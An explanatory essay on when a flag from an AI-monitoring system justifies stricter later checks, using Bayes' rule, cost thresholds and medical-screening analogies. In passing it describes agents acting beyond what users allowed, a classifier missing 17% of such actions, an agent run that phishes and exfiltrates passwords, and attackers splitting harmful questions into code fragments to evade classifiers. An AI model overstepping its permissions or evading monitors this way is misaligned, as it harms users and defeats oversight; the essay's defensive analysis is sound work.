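# When a warning sign should trigger closer checks in AI monitoring

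## What AI monitoring systems do and how a warning can change later checks

Companies that offer AI models to the public watch how people use the models and what the models do. Software does most of this watching because there is too much activity to review by hand. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the automated checks on Claude models have to process trillions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A *monitor* is a system that reads an AI model's inputs, outputs, internal activity or actions and scores how suspicious they are. A *monitoring pipeline* is a chain of monitors, usually with human reviewers near the end.

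A suspicious result from an early check can make later checks stricter. Whether it should, and by how much, depends on a few easily confused quantities and on what "stricter" means in each case.

### Who runs a pipeline

Monitoring happens while a model is in use. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes it from auditing a model before release and from investigating an incident afterwards. Monitoring is meant to detect misuse, where a person wants help with something harmful, and misalignment, where the model itself does something nobody asked for. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats automated detection as a safeguard against both.

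The model's developer usually runs the main monitoring pipeline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, describes a typical arrangement. A fast classifier sorts messages by topic, and anything related to biology, chemistry or cybersecurity goes to a slower "safety reasoner", a language model that decides whether a reply is dangerous enough to block. Another monitor reads the reasoning and actions of agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as a web browser or a command line. Accounts that exceed set risk thresholds get deeper automated review and sometimes human review.

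Cloud providers also run monitoring pipelines. At Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through Azure, authorised employees may review content flagged by the automated stages and confirm or correct its classification. Some approved customers are exempt from this human review. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that applications built on language models need their own monitoring, because all complex software has defects and operators should expect attacks as a normal part of running it.

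### Why one check is not enough

One obstacle to having a single excellent monitor read everything is the amount of computing it requires. Anthropic reports that its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and made the model refuse an additional 0.38% of harmless queries. A more careful monitor tends to need more computing per message, and almost all of the messages it reads are harmless.

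It can be hard to establish how rare harm is, because a company sees only what its monitors catch or people report. OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its staff use gives one indication. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system covered tens of millions of agent runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off a moderate-severity alert, many of them because employees were deliberately testing the system, and none set off one at the highest severity level. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs, and an alert does not prove that harm occurred.

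Monitors also make mistakes, both by flagging acceptable actions and by missing unacceptable ones. One feature of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a classifier to approve or block the agent's commands in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the deployed system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' real sessions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user allowed. The 17% is a rough estimate because the sample is small. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it.

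Nobody was trying to fool the classifier in those cases, but attackers do try. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe attackers who split a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces, scattered them through computer code, and told the model to reassemble the question and answer it. They state that no defence is perfectly robust.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

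Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, break a monitor into three parts: what it sees, how often it evaluates, and the function that turns what it sees into a *score*. In their experiments, the score runs from 1 to 10 and is the average of several readings by the same language model. The operator picks a *threshold*, and the monitor raises a *flag* when a score reaches it. If the monitor reads an agent's work message by message, scores may reach the threshold many times. Pramod and colleagues care most about the first time, because that is when somebody could step in.

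Two numbers describe how well a monitor performs at a given threshold. *Sensitivity*, usually called recall in machine-learning papers, is the share of harmful cases that it flags. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and *specificity* is one minus that rate. On the figures above, Claude Code's classifier has a sensitivity of about 83% and a false positive rate of 0.4%. Lowering the threshold raises both numbers, or at best leaves one unchanged, so an operator with the same monitor and the same information cannot catch more harm by moving the threshold without accepting at least as many false alarms.

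Calculating the chance that a flagged case is harmful requires both numbers and the *base rate*, the share of all cases, flagged or not, that are harmful. In an invented example, a service handles 1,000,000 exchanges, each consisting of one request and the model's reply, and 100 of them are harmful, so the base rate is 1 in 10,000. The first monitor has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

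| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All exchanges | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful exchanges but also flags 9,999 harmless ones. The *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged cases that are harmful, is 90 divided by 10,089, or about 0.9%. More than 99% of flags are false alarms because the 1% error rate applies to a very large number of harmless exchanges.

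On a test set in which half the exchanges are harmful, the same monitor's positive predictive value rises to almost 99%. Test sets often have this balance. In the main set of transcripts that Pramod and colleagues built for attacks split into innocent-looking steps, 582 of 1,165 are harmful. They point out that misuse is rare in the world but common in benchmarks, so they avoid measures that shift with the base rate and report sensitivity with the false positive rate held below 10%. Even that limit is high for the example above, where a 10% rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms.

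### What a flag is worth as evidence

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a monitor's result indicates harm, separately from the base rate. It is the probability of that result if the case is harmful divided by its probability if the case is harmless. For a flag, this is the sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, which in the example is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest when stated in odds:

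odds of harm after the result = odds of harm before the result × likelihood ratio of the result

The share of all exchanges that are both harmful and flagged is the share that are harmful times the sensitivity. The share that are both harmless and flagged is the share that are harmless times the false positive rate. Dividing the first share by the second gives the odds that a flagged exchange is harmful, which equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the ratio of the sensitivity to the false positive rate.

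Before any check, the odds of harm in the example are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies these odds by 90, giving 90 to 9,999, or roughly 1 to 111. That is a probability of 1 in 112, the 0.9% shown in the table. So a flag can be strong evidence of harm even when the flagged exchange is almost certainly fine.

The absence of a flag is also evidence. Its likelihood ratio is the share of harmful cases the monitor misses divided by the share of harmless cases it passes, here 0.10 / 0.99, or about 0.1. If an exchange passes the monitor, the odds that it is harmful fall to about 1 to 99,000, roughly a tenth of what they were.

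The classifier in Claude Code has a higher likelihood ratio than the invented monitor, at about 0.83 / 0.004, or a little over 200. If only 1 in 10,000 of the actions it judged were out of bounds (the true figure could be quite different), about 2% of its blocks would be correct.

Moving the threshold changes how strongly a flag indicates harm. If a lower threshold gives the example's monitor 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, the monitor catches five more harmful exchanges but raises 39,996 more false alarms. The likelihood ratio of a flag falls from 90 to 19, so each flag is weaker evidence of harm.

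### Four things called escalation

*Escalation* is any increase in scrutiny after a flag. It can take four quite different forms, and a single company may use all of them.

The simplest way a warning can change later checks is to trigger an extra check that would not otherwise have run. In Anthropic's newer classifier system, a *probe*, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations using almost no extra compute, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more powerful classifier. This second check brings in new evidence. In the running example, the more powerful classifier would read 10,089 exchanges instead of a million.

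A company can also keep the same checks but lower the threshold of a later one. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced safety filters", which raise the sensitivity of its detection models for people who repeatedly break its rules. Anthropic lifts the filters after a period with few or no violations. While they are in place, a message that would otherwise have passed can be flagged because of what its sender did earlier, even though the system has no new information about the message itself.

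A monitoring system can also tell a later checker about an earlier flag. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains how a model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of suicidal feeling or an intent to hurt others. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time and gives them to ChatGPT in later conversations when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Here the later checker is ChatGPT, which must judge whether an ordinary-looking request is safe to answer. Its threshold may stay the same, but it now takes the earlier signs into account.

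Finally, a monitoring system can respond more strongly. A ChatGPT user whose message trips a filter will typically see a warning or a blocked reply, and OpenAI says it bans accounts only in very limited circumstances. Going from a warning to a ban changes what happens to the user without providing any new information about them.

Policies often combine a stronger response with a change in how activity is checked. Under OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), accounts assessed as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests and monitors that take in more context. If misuse falls under such a policy, it is hard for outsiders to tell which measure reduced it. OpenAI warns in the same announcement that its safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate work.

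### One output, one run, one user

A monitoring system also has to assign suspicion to an output, an agent run or a user. An output might be one reply or one command. An agent run is the whole sequence of messages and actions (the *trajectory*) by which an agent carries out a task. Suspicion of a user covers all of that person's sessions.

Some harm is visible only in the larger units. Pramod and colleagues describe a run in which an agent drafts an email designed to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, logs in, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. They say a flag at message 1 would be far too early, and one at message 71 would come after the damage. OpenAI notes that a user can also combine steps that are each permissible, across sessions and even accounts, into a harmful whole. For this reason, Anthropic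 summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries to find activity such as automated influence campaigns that break the rules only in aggregate.

Counting users instead of exchanges also changes the base rate and the likelihood ratio. Suppose the million exchanges in the example come from 10,000 users who send 100 each. The base rate among users is 1 in 10,000 if one account sent all 100 harmful exchanges, but 1 in 100 if 100 accounts sent one each. Suppose the second case holds, and a user is marked suspicious after any flag. If the monitor's errors are independent from one exchange to the next, a harmless user has a 63% chance of at least one flag in 100 exchanges (one minus 0.99 to the power of 100), and a harmful user has a 96% chance. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.5, compared with 90 for a single exchange. The rule marks about 6,300 harmless users as suspicious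 while finding 96 of the 100 harmful ones.

Errors in real traffic are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. A security researcher may set off the same filter every day while most people never do, so false alarms would repeatedly affect a smaller group of users.

Long agent runs have a similar problem. If the false positive rate is 0.4% per action and errors are again assumed to be independent, a harmless run with 200 classified actions has about a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. To allow for this, Anthropic designed Claude Code so that the agent normally only has to retry once after a block. The system stops the agent and turns to a human only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

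A mistake about a user has worse consequences than a retry. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals from people whose accounts it had banned, and it overturned about 1,700 of the bans, or roughly 3% of appeals. This percentage can't be treated as the error rate for all bans, because many banned users never appeal and a failed appeal doesn't prove the ban was right.

The unit a company can monitor, such as a conversation or a user, depends on which requests it can link together. Some requests that software sends to OpenAI's models carry no lasting conversation identifier. OpenAI still monitors each of these requests, but it cannot join them into a complete run or automatically pause the conversation they belong to. Linking requests to a user can also be difficult, because one business account may serve thousands of people. OpenAI lets these customers attach an identifier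 for each end user, so that a flag can apply only to the person who caused it.

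## The argument for looking harder after a warning

In the running example, an exchange that the first monitor flags is still more than 99% likely to be harmless. The argument for examining it more closely anyway has five premises:

1. The warning shifts the odds of harm.
2. The later check adds information beyond the warning.
3. The later check has not already counted the warning.
4. The expected benefit of the later check exceeds its cost.
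5. The response fits the doubt that remains.

All five have to hold. Even when a flag is strong evidence, another check may not be worth doing if it takes a lot of resources or if its result will not change what the operator does.

### An objection to each premise

Some flags barely change the estimated odds of harm. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for AI agents that spend money, includes a signal for duplicate charges. The signal caught every fraudulent duplicate, but it also fired in 410 of the 411 sessions where an agent paid twice with no attacker present. Its likelihood ratio among duplicate payments is therefore almost exactly 1, so it cannot distinguish fraud from accident. For eight of the benchmark's twenty kinds of attack, detection was no better than chance. An operator who escalated on flags like these would be choosing what to check more closely almost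 at random.

The later check may also add little, because it can make the same mistakes as the monitor that raised the flag. The calculations below assume conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether an exchange is harmful, one check's result doesn't help predict the other's. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) makes the same assumption for medical tests, but notes that manufacturers usually report each test's performance separately and that results may be correlated in practice.

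It can be hard to tell whether the later check's score already takes the warning into account. If the later check is a language model that reads the earlier flag along with the message, its score may already reflect the flag, and the flag may also bias how it reads the message. The operator sees only the final score and has no simple way to remove the flag's effect.

Even an accurate check can have no benefit. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a defence against malicious instructions hidden in material that an AI system reads. The defence sent 1,628 of 5,000 requests to a language model for review, but the review did not change whether any request was flagged. The model rated some requests as less suspicious than they first appeared, but the system's policy did not let those ratings change the outcome. Using them would have removed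 57 false alarms and added 33 misses, which is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm.

Even two flags can leave a lot of doubt. If a second monitor as good as the first also flags an exchange in the running example, the probability of harm rises to about 45%, so more than half of the twice-flagged exchanges are harmless. That probability may be high enough to justify blocking a reply but far too low to justify closing an account. Milder responses are available. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic can switch a flagged request to a less capable model, or pause the conversation so that the user can edit the message and try again.

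A user can work around a mistaken flag only if they know about it. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's safeguards, partly because hidden ones could be narrower and raise very few false alarms. The company later called this the wrong trade-off and apologised, in a statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026).

### The cut-off for acting

Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, given everything the operator knows. Let C be the cost of blocking a harmless exchange and B the benefit of blocking a harmful one, which is the harm that the block prevents. Blocking has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile when

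p × B > (1 − p) × C

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) and by B gives

p / (1 − p) > C / B

The left side is the odds of harm. By Bayes' rule these are the odds before any check, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of each result. The operator should therefore block when

prior odds × likelihood ratio of the warning × likelihood ratio of the later check > C / B

The right side contains only costs and benefits. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants et al., 2019) makes this point about medical predictions, provided they are calibrated, meaning that 10% of the cases given a 10% risk turn out badly. In the paper's example, a correct diagnosis of ovarian cancer does 16 times as much good as a false one does harm, so doctors should intervene once the risk reaches 1 in 17, or about 6%.

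Suppose that in the running example a false block does 1 unit of harm and a correct block does 1,000 units of good. The operator should then block when the odds of a real problem are above 1 to 1,000, a probability of about 0.1%. This means blocking even something that is 99.8% likely to be fine. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example, in which a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

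Rearranging the rule shows how much evidence the later check has to supply:

likelihood ratio needed from the later check = (C / B) / (prior odds × likelihood ratio of the warning)

| Result of the first monitor | Odds of harm before the second check | Likelihood ratio needed to block |
|---|---|---|
| No first monitor | 1 to 9,999 | 10 |
| Flag | 1 to 111 | 0.11 |
| No flag | 1 to 99,000 | 99 |

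A warning greatly reduces the evidence needed from the next check to justify blocking an exchange. The operator should block any exchange whose probability of harm is above 0.1%, whether or not it was flagged. An unflagged exchange passes that cut-off only with evidence of harm stronger than 99 to 1. A flagged exchange is already above it, so the operator should block it unless the second check supplies evidence of innocence of at least 9 to 1.

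### Counting a warning twice

Monitors usually report a score instead of a likelihood ratio, so it is easy to confuse the threshold on the score with the standard for acting. Suppose the second check reports a probability of harm, and its developers calibrated it on data in which half the exchanges were harmful. Elkan proves a formula for converting such a probability to a population with a different base rate. For balanced data like these, the odds form of the formula multiplies the reported odds by the odds of harm in the new population.

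A score of 90% from the second check means odds of 9 to 1 on the balanced data. That score converts to a probability of about 7.5% for an exchange that the first monitor flagged, and about 0.009% for one it didn't flag. The operator should block the flagged exchange and pass the unflagged one, even though both got the same score. The right score threshold is 10% after a flag and 99% without one. It should be this much lower after a flag because the score does not yet take the flag into account.

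The mistake is to lower the 0.1% standard as well. Imagine an operator who reasons that a flag makes an exchange 90 times more suspicious, and so blocks flagged exchanges at one-ninetieth of the usual odds. The rule becomes

prior odds × 90 × likelihood ratio of the later check > (C / B) / 90

Lowering the cut-off for blocking by a factor of 90 after a flag counts the flag twice, because the flag has already raised the estimated odds of harm by that factor. An exchange that the first monitor flags and the second clears has odds of harm of about 1 to 1,100, which is below the proper cut-off of 1 to 1,000 but far above the lowered one of 1 to 90,000. The operator would therefore run a second check and block all 10,089 flagged exchanges regardless of the result. This would stop 9 more harmful exchanges but wrongly block 9,899 more harmless ones.

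The same error can occur without an explicit formula. Anthropic's enhanced safety filters, for example, use a lower threshold for people who have repeatedly broken the rules. This is sound if the detection model scores each message without using the person's history. If the score already reflects that history, lowering the threshold counts it twice.

*The threshold model revisited* describes another kind of double counting, in medicine. Some diseases are defined partly by the bad outcomes that treatment is meant to prevent, so those outcomes count toward both the probability of disease and the value of treating it. An AI monitoring system could similarly count severity twice if its score for how dangerous a message is combines likelihood with severity, and its operator then sets a lower threshold for severe topics.

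The one good reason for a warning to change the standard itself is that it changes the stakes. If a flag indicates that a conversation concerns nerve agents rather than petty fraud, a correct block is worth more, so C / B falls regardless of how probable harm is.

### When a second check is worth running

An operator uses the cut-off to decide how to act on a result. Whether to obtain the result is a separate decision, which doctors also face when a test is available. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the "testing" threshold, and should treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold. Testing is worthwhile only between the two, where the expected benefit of a changed decision outweighs the test's downsides.

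*Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) finds both thresholds by comparing the expected costs of three strategies. For a monitoring system, let S be the second check's sensitivity, F its false positive rate and T the cost of running it.

- Passing the exchange without the check costs p × B, the harm the operator fails to prevent.
- Blocking it without the check costs (1 − p) × C.
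- Running the check and following its result costs p × (1 − S) × B for misses, plus (1 − p) × F × C for false blocks, plus T.

Passing and checking cost the same at the lower threshold. Setting those two expressions equal and solving for p gives

lower threshold = (F × C + T) / (S × B + F × C)

Blocking and checking cost the same at the upper threshold, which gives

upper threshold = ((1 − F) × C − T) / ((1 − S) × B + (1 − F) × C)

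Suppose the second check in the running example carries a loss of 0.001, a thousandth of the loss from a false block, and has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. The lower threshold is then 0.011 / 900.01, or about 0.0012%, and the upper threshold is 0.989 / 100.99, or about 0.98%. Flagged exchanges, at 0.89%, fall between the thresholds and should get the second check, while unflagged exchanges, at 0.0010%, fall just below the lower one and should pass without it.

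The totals for the million exchanges show where the gain comes from. Net benefit is 1,000 for each correct block, minus 1 for each false block and 0.001 for each second check. It leaves out the amount for running the first monitor, which would be the same throughout.

| Policy | Harmful exchanges blocked | Harmless exchanges blocked | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every flagged exchange | 90 | 9,999 | 80,001 |
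| Run the second check on flagged exchanges and follow it | 81 | 100 | 80,890 |
| Run the second check on every exchange and follow it | 90 | 9,999 | 79,001 |

Without a second check, the operator should block every flagged exchange, because 0.89% is well over the 0.1% standard. The second check therefore catches no additional harm in this example. It lets through 9 harmful exchanges and 9,899 harmless ones that would otherwise be blocked, a slightly favourable trade-off given how the example weighs the two kinds of error. The main beneficiaries here are the people whom the first monitor wrongly flagged, although people often think of escalation as a way to catch more wrongdoers.

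Böttcher and Felder separate the value of a test's information from the cost of obtaining it, an approach they trace in part to Charles Sanders Peirce's 1884 formula for the profit from predicting tornadoes. The second check's information is worth about 0.089 per flagged exchange, so the check would be worth running even if it cost almost 90 times as much. The value is highest, at about 0.89, when the probability of harm is 0.1% and an operator without the check would have no preference between blocking and passing. A check that cost more than 0.89, such as a human reading the conversation, would never be worth running just to decide whether to block one reply.

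If the first monitor has not flagged an exchange, it is best to ignore the second monitor's result, even if the check is free. A flag from the second monitor alone leaves the odds of harm at about 1 to 1,100, which is too low to justify blocking. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent decision-maker never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before choosing, and this theorem also depends on the option to ignore the evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds precursors of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

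The conclusion that unflagged exchanges are not worth rechecking depends on treating the second check as a fixed yes-or-no test. Mungan shows in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* that treating a test this way when it produces a score makes the range of probabilities at which testing seems worthwhile too narrow, because the best cut-off depends on the probability of disease before the test. Suppose the second monitor, set to a stricter threshold, caught 70% of harmful exchanges and flagged only 0.1% of harmless ones. Running it on all the unflagged exchanges would stop 7 of the 10 remaining harmful ones, but would also cause about 990 false blocks and use 990 units of computing. The net gain would be about 5,000, which is more than the gain from rechecking the flagged exchanges. A company that reserves its better monitor for flagged traffic should therefore test stricter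 settings on unflagged traffic before concluding that it is not worth checking.

Experts run some checks when the chance of finding a problem is too low to justify them. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) trained an algorithm to predict the results of heart-attack tests in emergency rooms and compared its predictions with doctors' decisions to test. Valuing a year of life at $150,000, they concluded that hospitals should cut 49% of the tests.

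### How the answer moves with the costs

Each row below changes one of the example's assumptions and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Second check pays between | Flagged exchange (0.89%) | Unflagged exchange (0.0010%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0012% and 0.98% | Check | Pass |
| The check costs 0.1 | 0.012% and 0.88% | Block without checking | Pass |
| A false block costs 10 | 0.011% and 9.0% | Check | Pass |
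| A correct block is worth 100 | 0.012% and 9.0% | Check | Pass |
| A correct block is worth 10,000 | 0.00012% and 0.099% | Block without checking | Check |

The thresholds move closer together as the check uses more resources. Changing the value of a correct block moves both thresholds in the same direction, and a high enough value reverses the usual pattern of escalation. When a correct block is worth 10,000, the operator should block flagged exchanges at once and use the second check on the unflagged ones, because even a 0.0010% chance of missing such serious harm is worth investigating.

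Real decisions can be this sensitive. Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues (2013), in *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, worked out the thresholds for patients with fever in rural Burkina Faso. In the rainy season, a fever in an adult or older child had a 25.1% chance of being due to malaria. When they counted only deaths, testing was worthwhile at probabilities between 3% and 60.9%, so the advice was to test. When they included money, the test was not worth using at any probability, because it cost €0.71 and would have had to cost less than €0.64. The advice was then to give neither the test nor the standard drug, since treating without a test required a probability of at least 52.5%. With a cheaper drug, that threshold fell to 10.3%, so the same patient should have been treated without a test.

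### The costs nobody knows

The main objection to this argument is that an AI company cannot know the numbers it requires. The base rate is uncertain, and so is the benefit of blocking one dangerous answer, which depends on who asked, what they could have found elsewhere, and whether they would have succeeded. Provost and Fawcett observe in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* that costs and base rates in fraud detection are also rarely known precisely and keep changing.

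Medicine has far better data than AI monitoring, yet doctors' thresholds for treatment can still differ widely from calculated ones. de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, found that calculations from expected harms put the threshold for treating tuberculosis of the lungs at a probability of about 2–3%, while most doctors said they would not treat below 20–50%. One possible explanation in the paper is that doctors give more weight to a death caused by unnecessary treatment than to a death from untreated disease. AI companies could similarly give more weight to wrongly blocking customers than to missing misuse, since blocked customers complain and the victims of misuse may never learn that an AI model was involved.

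The usual reply is sensitivity analysis, which means varying the uncertain numbers over every plausible value and checking whether the decision changes. Wynants and colleagues suggest starting from the smallest and largest number of false positives that people would accept to find one true case. In *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024) reverse the calculation by starting with the probability, so the decision-maker only has to judge whether missing a case is more than a certain number of times worse than acting needlessly. For a flagged exchange in the running example, that number is 111. It is about 1.2 if both monitors flag the exchange, and about 1,100 if the second monitor clears it. An operator may be sure that helping to build a weapon is more than 111 times as bad as refusing a student's question, but have no idea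 whether it is more than 1,100 times as bad.

With the example's other figures unchanged, the second check is worth running on flagged exchanges when the benefit of a correct block is between about 1.4 and 1,100 times the harm of a false one. Above 1,100, the operator should block flagged exchanges without checking them further. To justify responding to a flag, the operator therefore only needs to know that the ratio is above about 1.4. The choice between checking and blocking is less certain, because the assumed ratio of 1,000 is close to the 1,100 threshold.

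The base rate can vary about as much without changing the decision. With the original costs, rechecking flagged exchanges is worthwhile if anywhere from 1 in 7.4 million to 1 in 9,100 exchanges is harmful. Errors in the two estimates can also cancel out. If harm is ten times rarer than the operator thought but each case is ten times worse, the decision barely changes. It depends mostly on the expected harm per exchange, which may be easier to bound than either number alone.

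Sensitivity analysis settles little when the plausible values lie on both sides of a threshold. Anthropic has had to choose under that kind of uncertainty. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company explains that it expected many false positives among legitimate biology users and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. In cybersecurity, the company maintains that Fable 5 gives attackers no unique capability. *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and the company promises to reduce those errors. If Anthropic is right about the model's limited value to attackers, each correct block in cybersecurity prevents less harm than one in biology, and so justifies fewer false alarms.

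Good's theorem supports running every feasible check, on the grounds that more information cannot hurt, only for someone with definite probabilities and values. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not extend to people whose probabilities or values are imprecise, under the plausible theories of how such people should decide. An operator who can say only that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million exchanges are harmful has imprecise probabilities, and so needs a reason for running a further check even when the check is free.

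## Two tests in a row in medical screening

Medical screening programmes have long given a second test to people whose first result was suspicious, and they record how many of those people turn out to be ill. They have therefore measured much of what an AI company has to guess, including how common the problem is and what happens to people after a false alarm.

### Requiring both flags or accepting either

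In *serial testing*, a case counts as positive only if both checks flag it. In *parallel testing*, a flag from either check is enough. Let S1 and S2 be the sensitivities of the two checks, and F1 and F2 their false positive rates.

The first check flags a share S1 of the harmful cases. If the checks are conditionally independent, the second check flags a share S2 of those, just as it would of any other harmful cases. The same reasoning applies to harmless cases, so for serial testing

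sensitivity = S1 × S2

specificity = 1 − F1 × F2

In parallel testing, a harmful case escapes only if both checks miss it, and a harmless case passes only if both checks clear it. This gives

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − S1) × (1 − S2)

specificity = (1 − F1) × (1 − F2)

The table applies these rules to the million exchanges in the running example, where 100 are harmful and every monitor has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate.

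| Rule for the final flag | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Positive predictive value | Further checks run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 0 |
| Two in series | 81 | 100 | 45% | 10,089 |
| Three in series | 73 | 1 | 99% | 10,270 |
| Two in parallel | 99 | 19,898 | 0.5% | 989,911 |

A second check in series raises the positive predictive value from under 1% to about 45% but lowers sensitivity from 90% to 81%. A second check in parallel catches nine more harmful exchanges than the first monitor alone, but it doubles the false alarms and has to read everything the first monitor did not flag.

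The exact figures assume that the two checks err independently, and real checks often share mistakes, but the direction of the changes is the same either way. Serial testing can never catch more harm than the weaker of its two checks would alone. If a pipeline sends only flagged traffic to a better monitor, that monitor therefore cannot catch anything the first one missed.

However, a second check can make it practical to use a more sensitive first monitor. Used alone, the lower threshold considered earlier, with 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, added almost 40,000 false alarms. When a second check follows, the lower threshold catches between 4 and 5 more harmful exchanges and adds only about 400 false alarms, but the second monitor has to read about 50,000 exchanges instead of 10,000.

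### More tests as the disease gets rarer

A person diagnosed with HIV starts treatment for life, so the World Health Organization (WHO) wants at least 99% of positive diagnoses to be correct. Until 2019, it advised countries where more than 5% of people have HIV to diagnose after two positive tests in a row, and countries below that level to require three. WHO's *Preventing HIV misdiagnosis* (2023) explains that it now recommends three everywhere because, in most testing services, fewer than 5% of the people tested now have the virus. The table gives modelled results per 100,000 people tested.

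| Share of people tested who have HIV | False diagnoses with two tests | False diagnoses with three | Infections missed with two tests | Infections missed with three | Predictive value with two tests | Predictive value with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43 | 0.9 | 100 | 120 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 45 | 0.9 | 50 | 60 | 99.1% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 47 | 1.0 | 10 | 12 | 95.4% | 99.9% |
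| 0.5% | 48 | 1.0 | 5 | 6 | 91.2% | 99.8% |

Two tests produce about the same number of false diagnoses in every row, because most of the people tested in each row don't have HIV. The number of correct diagnoses falls from about 9,900 to about 500, so the few dozen false diagnoses make up a growing share of all diagnoses. Survey data from Nigeria fit the model, with the two-test strategy having a predictive value of 94% in a population where 1.4% had HIV.

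The third test removes nearly all the false diagnoses but misses about a fifth more infections. When 10% of the people tested have HIV, it prevents 42 false diagnoses and misses 20 more infections. At 0.5%, it prevents 47 and misses one more. The test is also cheap because so few people reach it, adding about $1,600 to a total of $365,000 when 1% of the people tested have HIV.

The relevant base rate is the share of infected people among those who come for testing, which can differ from the share in the whole country. This rate falls as a programme succeeds, because fewer people remain undiagnosed. The same could happen in AI monitoring. If a company's safeguards drive most attackers away, a larger share of flags will be false alarms, even though the monitors are as good as before.

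WHO rejects using a third test to break the tie when the first test is positive and the second is negative. In one study it cites, 123 of 129 false positive results came from a tiebreaker. In the running example, the second monitor clears 9 harmful and 9,899 harmless exchanges. A third monitor of the same quality would flag 8 of those harmful exchanges and 99 of the harmless ones. This would double the false alarms, and only about 8% of the exchanges it flags would be harmful. Under the assumptions made earlier, 8% is more than enough to justify blocking a reply. It would be a poor basis for closing an account, which is closer to a diagnosis that commits someone to lifelong treatment.

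If a clinic mixes up two people's samples, all three tests can give the same wrong result, so WHO asks for a complete retest before treatment starts, by a different health worker and ideally at a different site. The choice of products also matters. *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines* found that some combinations fell below the 99% standard because their tests shared false reactions.

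### Rechecking before anyone is told

Newborn screening looks for rare inherited disorders in drops of blood dried on a card. The first test has to be cheap because every baby gets it. It often uses mass spectrometry, which identifies molecules by their mass and so can confuse a sign of disease with a harmless compound that weighs the same, as *Current State and Innovations in Newborn Screening* explains. If the result is abnormal, many laboratories run a slower, more expensive "second-tier" test on the same blood. This test adds information that the first could not provide, and may do so by separating the confusable compounds first or by measuring a different substance.

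*Screening Pathways through China, the Asia Pacific Region, the World* reports that Hu, Yang and colleagues followed this procedure for two groups of metabolic disorders in Zhejiang province, China. The first test flagged 239 of 145,444 babies. The second left 15 positive, of whom 8 had a disorder. The second test therefore raised the share of positives that were correct from 3% to 53%.

A laboratory in Minnesota sent a much larger share of its samples for a second test. *The Combined Impact of CLIR Post-Analytical Tools and Second Tier Testing* reports that in 2012 and 2013 the laboratory screened 142,517 newborns, ran 1,618 second-tier tests and found four true cases. It was looking for a slightly different set of disorders, so the two programmes are not directly comparable. Still, a laboratory can tolerate a first test whose positive results are wrong more than 99% of the time if it runs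 the second test before anyone calls the parents. Without a second test, the first round of follow-up costs about $1,500 per false positive, according to an estimate quoted in *Development of Strategies to Decrease False Positive Results in Newborn Screening*.

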